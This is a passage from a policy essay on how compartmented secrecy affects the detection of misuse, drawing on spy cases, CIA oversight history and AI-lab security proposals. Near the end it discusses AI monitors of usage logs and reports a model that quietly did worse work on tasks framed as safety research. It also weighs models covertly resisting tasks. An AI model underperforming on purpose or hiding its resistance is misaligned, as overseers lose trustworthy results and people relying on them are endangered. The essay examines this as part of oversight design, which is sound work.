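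The women at the Oak Ridge control panels could not have signed such a petition, because they did not know there was a bomb. The episode supports the premise that people who understand a secret program may object to it. It also shows that their willingness to object depends heavily on what they risk by doing so. In the confidential poll, 127 of the 150 scientists preferred something milder than the most effective military use, but only 70 people signed the petition, and nobody went to a newspaper. In the earlier formula, *s* might be very high for answering a confidential poll and close to zero for telling the public.

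The president had legal authority to use the bomb, so using it was not misuse in the sense of being unlawful or illegitimate. But a complaint about misuse would have gone through the same channels, and the general whose project the petition challenged controlled them.

### Ames and Hanssen

The two most damaging American spies of the late Cold War both worked in counterintelligence, catching spies. One of them, Aldrich Ames, was a CIA officer responsible for counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. In 1985 he sold Moscow the names of nearly all the CIA's important Soviet agents, and at least ten of them died as a result. He needed many of those names for his work, so, like Fuchs, he had the most valuable secrets within his own compartment. After the losses, the CIA restricted knowledge of new Soviet cases to a much smaller group, which appears to have protected some of them, though Ames's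 transfer to Rome in 1986 probably helped too.

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001, and took a lot of material he didn't need for his job. He searched the bureau's computerized case files for anything Moscow might want, and for his own name and address to see whether investigators suspected him. The FBI had a need-to-know rule, but its computers did not enforce it well.

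Hanssen's case is the better argument for stricter compartments. Against someone like Ames they can only reduce the number of names each officer holds.

### From need-to-know to need-to-share, and back

The attacks of September 11, 2001 persuaded many officials that the agencies had restricted information too tightly. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described how the agencies had handled information about two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda member, had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi, his companion, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put the two men on the State Department's watchlist until August 2001. When an FBI agent in New York then asked to join the search for Mihdhar, FBI headquarters refused, citing rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. The commission found that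 the officials involved had misunderstood those rules.

The commission objected that need-to-know depends on someone knowing in advance who will need a piece of information, and it recommended moving toward a culture of sharing. In this case, the person who needed the information was an agent whom nobody had thought to tell. The same argument applies to abuse, because a security officer can list the people who need a target list to process it, but not the people who would notice something wrong with it.

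One result was that the State Department made a large collection of diplomatic cables available on the military's Secret-level network, which hundreds of thousands of people could use. Chelsea Manning, a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of these cables in 2010, along with nearly half a million reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to WikiLeaks. One of the first cables published came from the US embassy in Iceland, which had nothing to do with her work in Baghdad.

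Security officials saw this as the predictable result of wide sharing, and the State Department soon took its cables off the network. But Manning also leaked a video of a US helicopter crew killing a group of men in Baghdad, including two Reuters employees, because she thought the public should see it. The same access let her recognize what she believed was wrongdoing and copy an archive she could not have read in full.

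| Person | Position | What stricter compartments might have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Physicist doing implosion calculations | Some of what he learned outside his own work |
| Hall | Junior physicist on implosion experiments | Some of what he learned outside his own work |
| Greenglass | Machinist | Little, because his access was already narrow |
| Koval | Radiation safety officer | His wide access, but somebody had to check for radiation |
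| Ames | CIA counterintelligence officer | Some of the names |
| Hanssen | FBI counterintelligence agent | His searches of files unrelated to his job |
| Manning | Army intelligence analyst | Most of the cables |

All seven were eventually caught or identified, so the table may not represent spies in general. Undetected spies may have been better at staying within what their jobs required.

### Spies and bugs at AI companies

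AI companies are already losing secrets to insiders. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun to compartment its research. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* described a practice the company called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, employees had to check that a colleague had been read into the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company also kept some technology on isolated computers and put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. It reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model to imitate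 the answers of an existing one. Compartmentation doesn't prevent distillation, because distillation uses answers that the model gives to customers.

The tents also left large gaps. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The amount of code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one did not contain the model weights. In August 2026, according to one source, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

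On September 30, 2026, staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers and that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, cameras had recorded him near the room half a dozen times, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture, and he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

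These are still allegations. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that the engineer was out on bond by late November and that his lawyer looked forward to defending the case. If the allegations are true, they are fairly good evidence for compartmentation, because a man with a job inside the company had to plant a microphone to hear meetings he could not attend. They also show a gap in the compartments, since an AI assistant with wide access apparently answered his questions about executives. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach.

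*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles. Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also warned in its stock market filing of applicants with false identities and of foreign states pressuring employees after they join. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

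These hires make sense, given what the companies have to lose. But the new staff also bring habits from agencies where people rarely ask what the next office is doing. A monitoring system built to catch spies will also catch employees who copy files for an inspector, since both do much the same thing on the network. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 for allegedly mishandling confidential information, which raised questions about oversight and independent testing. Even if the company was right about all three, their colleagues may now think harder before showing a worrying result to anyone outside their team.

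### What the security proposals say about need-to-know

In the most detailed current proposal, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentation the "central organizing principle" for protecting training methods. They define five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. To show how the levels differ, they imagine a Dr. Chen, who selects training data at an AI company and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

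- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
- At level 1, the company secures its accounts and devices, but any employee can still open the other team's files.
- At level 2, she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary.
- At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and its own non-disclosure agreement. She gets a sanitized summary through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind.
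- At level 4, two people must approve the request. Her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it turned up elsewhere.
- At level 5, she does not know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through administrators who cannot read the technical content, and two people hand over the answer on a physical storage device.

Compartmenting limits what a spy can steal. At level 4, a foreign service that planted an employee in Dr. Chen's team would get only that team's secrets, and would have to start again to get another team's. Level 5 also prevents staff from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

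But suppose Dr. Chen notices that the data her team must prepare teaches the model to favor one official, and she wants to know whether the training team is doing anything similar. At level 2 she could ask over lunch, and a friendly colleague might tell her. At level 3 her question would leave a record, and at level 4 any document she showed to a journalist would be traceable to her. At level 5 she would not know whom to ask. Each measure that hinders a spy also hinders her, because she too wants information from a compartment she doesn't work in.

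Some of the measures could help an insider notice or report misuse. From level 2 upwards, the proposal includes whistleblower protection. At level 4 it adds compulsory vacations and job rotation, so that a replacement may notice irregularities the usual person has hidden. Banks use the same measures against embezzlers, and they could expose a manager's private use of a model as easily as a theft.

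Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deal only with the theft and leakage of training methods, so they do not consider how compartmentation affects people's ability to recognize misuse. They acknowledge its other drawbacks. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so the ban on working in two top compartments is particularly hard on them. The highest level may also involve travel restrictions and on-site housing. The 20 experts they consulted agreed that compartmentation was essential but disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the drawbacks. The proposal leaves companies to decide which methods belong at which level.

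Recruitment is another difficulty. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers originally come from China, and many of them might not pass a government background check. A project that still wanted their help might give them narrow tasks in outer compartments, where they would be less able than other staff to recognize an abuse and would have more to lose by reporting one.

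### Junior and senior misusers

Compartmentation does protect people from insiders who would misuse their personal data. Two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the government, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Alzabarah was an engineer who kept the site running and didn't need to see users' details for his job. Software that enforced a need-to-know rule could have stopped him. The NSA has had smaller cases, in which staff deliberately misused the agency's surveillance powers. In 2013 its inspector general told a senator about 12 confirmed instances in ten years, many of which involved looking up partners or acquaintances.

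AI would make such people more dangerous. One analyst with an unrestricted model could search a whole city's messages for an ex-wife's friends, and one engineer with free access to the training code might build a hidden loyalty into a model used by millions. Separating access to the model from access to the data, and permission to run a model from permission to change it, makes both abuses much harder. AI Frontiers reports that after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began requiring two authorized people to approve decisions about sensitive data and other high-risk tasks.

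A leader is in a different position from a junior analyst. Suppose that misusing a model requires the tracking tool, the messages and an entry in the file of approved searches, each in a separate compartment. The analyst would have to ask for help from three colleagues who have no obligation to give it. If each had an even chance of agreeing, he would succeed one time in eight, and anyone who refused could report him. With six compartments, he would succeed about one time in 64.

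The head of the agency does not need favors, because he can order each of the three to do a routine task. Each then sees only a third of the operation, and would see even less if he divided the work among six people. Adding compartments therefore makes misuse harder for the analyst, but it also makes the agency head's own misuse harder to recognize.

The leader also has a say in who is given access. Helms used that power when the CIA barred its own inspectors from the CHAOS files, and the White House used it to keep all but one of the Office of Legal Counsel's lawyers out of Stellar Wind. Both could give security reasons that were not absurd, since any extra reader might have been a spy like Aldrich Ames.

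Many people rank between the analyst and the head of the agency. A division chief may control one compartment and have no access to the others, so he can hide an abuse from his own staff but needs outside help to carry out a large one. A company executive may control the model weights but not the customer's network. Compartmentation restrains these people as long as someone else controls the compartments they need, but not once one person can open every compartment and decide who else may enter.

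Such a person could adopt the strictest level of the RAND proposal in full, on the sincere advice of the security staff. The measures would keep foreign spies out of the program, but they would also prevent Dr. Chen from ever learning who worked in the next building, and she would have no reason to suspect that this was deliberate.

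## Who could see across the compartments?

A defender of compartmentation can reply that Ana and Dr. Chen do not need to recognize abuse, because other people are assigned to look for it. An inspector uncovered the CIA's LSD tests in 1963, and overseers have gained stronger legal powers since then. If overseers reliably catch misuse, a program can keep its ordinary staff ignorant without much danger. To catch it reliably, they would have to hear of a program in time, see enough of it to judge, and have the power to stop it.

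### Inspectors and committees

The CIA's inspector general once answered only to the director, so the agency could shut his staff out of the CHAOS files. A 1989 law made the post more independent. The president now nominates the inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The inspector general can open investigations and has a right to the agency's records. The director can still halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, including the Defense Department's.

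The Senate and the House each set up a permanent intelligence committee after the inquiries of the 1970s. The agencies must normally keep all committee members informed, but the rules are looser for covert action, which is a secret attempt to influence events abroad without revealing the US role. Under a 1980 law, the president can limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders if extraordinary circumstances affecting vital US interests make this essential. The eight are the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and the two party leaders in each chamber (Cumming, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, 2010). A 2013 edition of the same Congressional Research Service study records that Congress later amended the procedure in an intelligence act for fiscal year 2010. The president must now give the other committee members at least a general description of what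 the leaders heard. This makes the action what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because the other members know there is something to ask about.

The Pentagon reports its special access programs to different legislators. Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs*, it cannot start one until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, with their defense subcommittees. Each year the Pentagon must also send them a brief description of every program, with its milestones and costs. If the secretary of defense decides that including some of this information would harm national security, he can leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, at most 12 people. These are the "waived" programs.

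Even a full annual report may reveal little. If the intelligence chief who spied on the opposition ran a military agency, he could accurately describe his program as "AI software for tracking foreign agents" and accurately report its cost without disclosing the spying.

In 2021 Congress barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures*, does not mention the president. As of August 2026, the secretary could also still waive parts of the annual reports.

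### Who knew about the CIA's secret prisons?

The CIA's detention program is a good test of these overseers, because Senate investigators later reviewed more than six million pages of records. After September 11 the agency held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on 39 of them, including waterboarding and up to 180 hours of sleep deprivation. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) shows when the CIA briefed each group of overseers and officials.

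| Who | First briefed on the techniques | How far the program had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the House intelligence committee | Early September 2002 | About a month of use |
| Chairman and vice chairman of the Senate committee | September 27, 2002 | Nearly two months of use |
| The CIA's inspector general | After a detainee died in November 2002 | At least 22 detainees held |
| The secretaries of state and defense | September 2003 | Over a year of use |
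| President Bush, by a CIA officer | April 2006 | Techniques used on 38 of the 39 |
| The rest of the Senate committee | September 6, 2006 | 117 of the 119 detainees already taken into custody |

The date given for when the president learned of the techniques comes from CIA records. Bush wrote in his memoir that he had approved the techniques, so he may have heard of them earlier from someone else.

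Committee staff had already proved useful before the interrogations began. In February 2002 they asked who had reviewed the legality of the CIA's new power to detain people. A CIA participant replied that the discussion with the staff was "the only peer review" the agency's lawyers had taken part in. Once the CIA was using the interrogation techniques, it refused to read in any committee staff except the two staff directors.

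The few legislators who knew asked questions. The House leaders questioned whether the techniques were legal, and a CIA lawyer deleted the sentence recording this from the draft record of the meeting. Bob Graham, the Senate committee's chairman, wanted his staff to visit the prisons and interview interrogators. CIA officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and put off the next briefing until he had left the committee. Jay Rockefeller, who became vice chairman in 2003, wrote in his additional views, published with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence study, that at times he could not consult his own counsel or other members. He had the same difficulty with Stellar Wind in 2003.

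The overseers also did not know which records existed. In 2005 the CIA destroyed videotapes of two detainees' interrogations. After *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told the Senate committee that he would have provided the tapes if it had asked. In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study*, a speech she gave as the committee's chairman, Feinstein (2014) said the committee had not known there were any tapes. According to a 2003 CIA memorandum, an earlier chairman, Pat Roberts, had agreed to their destruction, but he disputes this.

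Wider briefings quickly led to objections. Five days after the full committee heard about the program, Senator John McCain told the CIA that waterboarding and sleep deprivation were torture. Two weeks later Dianne Feinstein wrote to Hayden that she could not understand why the agency needed the program. Three more senators on the committee had objected in writing by May 2007. In February 2008 both chambers voted to restrict the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's manual, but Bush vetoed the bill and Congress could not override him. The program ended only when Barack Obama became president in January 2009. Briefing more legislators had therefore made recognition much more likely, but the briefings came too late for nearly all the detainees.

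The inspector general achieved more than the legislators in less time. A review he finished in May 2004 found that the CIA was not waterboarding people in the way it had described to the Justice Department. After hearing from the department, the CIA's director suspended the interrogation techniques that month, although the agency obtained new approvals over the summer. The inspector general's staff had interviewed people and read records, whereas the legislators had mostly listened to briefings. The Senate committee voted 14 to 1 for its investigation after a few of its staff had read the CIA's cables about two detainees. According to Feinstein, the cables differed starkly from Hayden's testimony.

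In its formal reply, CIA (2013), the agency rejects the charge that it resisted oversight. It argues that misleading everyone on that scale would have required a conspiracy lasting years and including three directors. According to the reply, the White House decided who had a need-to-know and restricted access on the committees to their leaders, though the CIA was "comfortable" with the limit. The leaders received regular briefings, some from the inspector general, who carried out two major reviews and at least 29 investigations of misconduct. The CIA also complained that the Senate's investigators had interviewed nobody. Feinstein blamed a criminal investigation under way at the time and said the Senate's investigators had used the inspector general's interview records instead.

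Officials disagreed about whether the rule for covert action applied. The newsletter Secrecy News noted that Dennis Blair, Obama's first director of national intelligence, did not consider the program covert action and thought notice of it should not have been limited.

The committee approved its study by only nine votes to six, and the study's charge of deliberate deception is still disputed. But both sides agree that for four years only the committee's leaders knew about the program. Whether the CIA or the White House shut the others out matters little for judging the reply about overseers, because a senator who learns only what a program's leaders choose to report is not much better placed than Ana to recognize an abuse.

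### Splitting power instead of knowledge

Separation of duties splits the power to act, so that no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone. In a bank, one clerk may enter a large payment and a second clerk release it. Both can see who is getting the money, and the second clerk is there to notice problems. Under compartmentation, one clerk might see the amount and the other the account number, and neither could tell that the money was going to the manager's brother.

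An AI program could apply the same rule to searches of people's messages. An analyst would propose a search, and a lawyer from another office would have to approve it before the software could run it. The lawyer would see both the target and the legal authority. The NSA's lawyers, by contrast, had to vouch for Stellar Wind without reading the legal opinion behind it.

Forethought recommends separation of duties for building models as well. Different teams should control different stages of development, and people should still staff those teams after AI can do the technical work. Several people should review all the code. Running a version of the model without its safeguards could require permission from more than one person. Staff could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them, and store copies in several places, so that anyone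 who tampered with the model would have to change every copy to hide the tampering. These rules have to bind senior executives too, since they are most able to demand an exception.

Separation of duties does not require everyone to know everything. The lawyer could approve searches without knowing how the model works, and the engineers could check each other's code without seeing a target. But these checks take time, and busy people may approve whatever they get. A lawyer with 200 requests a day has about two minutes for each. If the same agency head can promote or dismiss both the analyst and the lawyer, the second signature may add little protection. It is a stronger check if the signer works for another institution.

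### Thirty reviewers who read the usage records

A program can keep its weights and training methods in narrow compartments while letting more cleared people see who uses the system and for what, because a usage record need not contain anything that would help a thief copy the model. It could show the date, the office and the user, the model, the computing power used, the stated purpose, the people or places searched for and the legal authority.

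In the earlier example, only 20 of the program's 1,000 people, who are split into ten compartments, understand the abuse. This version adds 30 outside reviewers who can see the usage records of all ten compartments. Ten work for the inspector general, ten for congressional committees (divided between the parties), five for the surveillance court and five for the company that supplied the AI model.

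| Misuse | What the usage records would show | Would the reviewers catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A nightly search of 20 opposition politicians' messages | The same 20 Americans every night, with no court order | Probably |
| The same search with a false legal basis | An authorization that looks normal | Only if they can check it with the court |
| Training a hidden loyalty into the next model | A large computing job with a vague purpose | Perhaps, but auditors would have to examine the code and data |
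| Taking control of military supply systems overnight | Strange commands, which they read the next morning | Too late, unless an alarm reached them at once |

If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of recognizing the abuse while it lasts, and a one-in-five chance of reporting it after recognizing it, then each has a 1 in 15 chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 1 − (14/15)^30, or about 87%. For the 20 insiders alone, with a 1% chance each, the chance was only 18%.

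That improvement depends heavily on the reviewers' willingness to report. If they were as reluctant as the insiders, with a 1% chance instead of one in five, the chance of a report from any of the 30 would be only about 10%. A figure above 1% seems reasonable for people whose job is to raise problems, and five of the six Justice Department officials with access to Stellar Wind came to think its legal basis was flawed. The reviewers' institutions would also have to act independently. If everyone followed the head of their own institution, there would be four decisions instead of 30, and the chance of a report would fall from 87% to 24%.

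The reviewers would create a new risk of theft. If each has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is about 3%. That is much lower than the 63% chance of a spy among the 1,000 staff, but a spy on the staff would normally see only one compartment. A spy like Aldrich Ames among the reviewers could tell a foreign government whom the United States was watching in all ten compartments. He could not give away the weights or the training methods, because the usage records do not contain them.

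The program could reduce the damage by replacing names with codes and categories, such as "member of Congress" or "foreign citizen abroad". Reviewers could read the records in a guarded room and see a name only if two reviewers from different institutions agreed that they needed it. A spy would learn roughly how much the program searched and where, but few identities. Someone outside the program would have to assign the categories, because otherwise the leader could label a senator a foreign agent.

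Somebody must also keep the records. Helms had the MKULTRA files destroyed, and the CIA's interrogation tapes were also destroyed. An agency head would find it much harder to destroy a second copy held by a court or Congress.

### Three proposals for sharing information

Current proposals differ mainly in who would receive the information. The disclosures about abilities, written rules and computing power that Forethought recommends would also cover models that only a developer's own staff use. Developers would report as well who is using the models, how well the models follow their rules, what safeguards exist against a coup, and how large they think the risk is. Publishing everything would be the best protection against a small group seizing power, but it could help foreign spies or terrorists. When information must stay secret, these people should still receive it:

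- a significant number of the project's employees
- officials in the executive branch
- several legislators from every major party
- expert bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors

The auditors would have enough access to check that the information was accurate and that any deletions were justified. Access to the models themselves would depend on how dangerous they are. Employees and auditors should be able to use AI that does AI research, so that nobody can give a model a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for them to detect. Only a few people should be able to use models' military abilities, with oversight from several government bodies.

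*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, proposes a narrower arrangement called "targeted transparency" for models that companies use internally before, or instead of, releasing them. An oversight board would tell the staff who use such a model what it can do before the company starts using it, and who may use it under what conditions. The board would share the same information with a government agency if national security was at stake. The board itself would have logs and software that flags unusual patterns of use. The public would get little more than an outline of the safeguards, because details might encourage rivals to race.

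Informing the staff matters because, as Stix and colleagues point out, people may use an internal model without knowing its dangerous abilities or how the company plans to apply it. The government agency is a sensible recipient if the misuser is a company executive, but not if it is the president, who may control the agency. Stix and colleagues do not consider government-led projects. Forethought's list avoids depending on an agency the president may control by including legislators from opposing parties, although each added recipient is another person spies could recruit.

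Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from 2026, moves the records into the government's own hands, partly because many supply contracts forbid companies to keep any data. It has four main proposals for oversight:

- Agencies would log all their use of AI, and the logs would count as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will.
- Software would automatically flag suspicious activity to an outside body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee.
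- New whistleblower rules for national security work would, above all, let insiders talk to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security work.

These measures would address a major failure in the detention program, where Congress depended on briefings, because a committee that received an automatic flag would not have to wait for the CIA to schedule a briefing. Congress would still have to pass the rules, and Forethought sees the annual defense and intelligence bills as an opportunity to do so. It also expects legislators to be more interested in oversight when the president's opponents control Congress. A committee run by the president's allies might ignore the same flag.

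### Could an AI system be the witness?

If AI replaces most of a program's staff, it will also replace most of the people who could refuse an order. Forethought gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI model might refuse some orders in their place, since it processes the target lists and messages and has no career to threaten.

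Developers could train a model to refuse unlawful work, to report it, or both. Forethought recommends that models refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security, and that they alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. A refusal prevents only the work the model was asked to do, and the user can turn to another model or a person. A report can bring in someone with the power to investigate, but it also discloses secret information, possibly by mistake.

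A model may have no more information than Ana does. In one session it might receive a single politician's messages and a request to summarize them, with no sign that the same thing is happening in 19 other sessions or that no court has approved the search. Forethought points out that some misuse looks like legal activity such as lobbying, and that the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. It therefore recommends reviewing logs afterwards, together with information about each user's role and duties. A second AI model could do much of this review. But a monitor with access to the logs of all ten compartments would be a valuable target for spies, and a leader who controlled it could use it to find employees who asked awkward questions.

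If one copy of a model fails to recognize an abuse, the other copies will probably fail in the same way, much like the teams whose members all followed their leader. Thousands of copies therefore count as close to one participant in the objection formula. Monitors from several companies would be more independent, as long as the official they were watching could not retrain them all.

False alarms are another difficulty. Say a program runs a million sessions a week, and ten of them are part of an abuse. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one ordinary session in a thousand would raise about 1,009 alarms, nine of them real. Each of the 30 reviewers would get about 34 a week, which is manageable if most take only minutes to dismiss. If the monitor wrongly flagged one ordinary session in a hundred, each reviewer would get more than 330 and might soon start dismissing them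 unread.

In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose rules for handling reports from AI systems. A system could report only through approved channels. Reports would normally go first to the organization's compliance office and could move up to an independent auditor and then a regulator, though an urgent report could skip the first stage. Someone would check that the system had legitimate access to the information, that the allegation was serious, and that reliable evidence did not contradict it. The rules would also protect against false reports and outsiders who exploit the channel to extract secrets.

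In a classified program, the compliance office may answer to the person misusing the AI. An air-gapped network prevents the model from contacting anyone outside, so the program would have to give an independent recipient a terminal on the network. The AI supplier is a doubtful choice of recipient, because its staff may have no need-to-know and could do little about a model already in use. An inspector general can investigate, but the director can stop the investigation. Sending each report to both the inspector general and a court or committee would make it harder for one official to suppress it. Even then, the recipient would need time and expertise, since a judge who sees a single report without the facts may accept the agency's explanation.

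The stated purpose of a task may also affect how a model behaves. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on tasks framed as safety research, without saying so. A model might therefore also respond to a stated improper purpose, such as political spying, although that is very different from safety research.

In a classified program, covert resistance of this kind could spoil a lawful operation and endanger soldiers who relied on the results. It would also do little against misuse, because the user would see only a bad result and reviewers would find no refusal in the logs to investigate.
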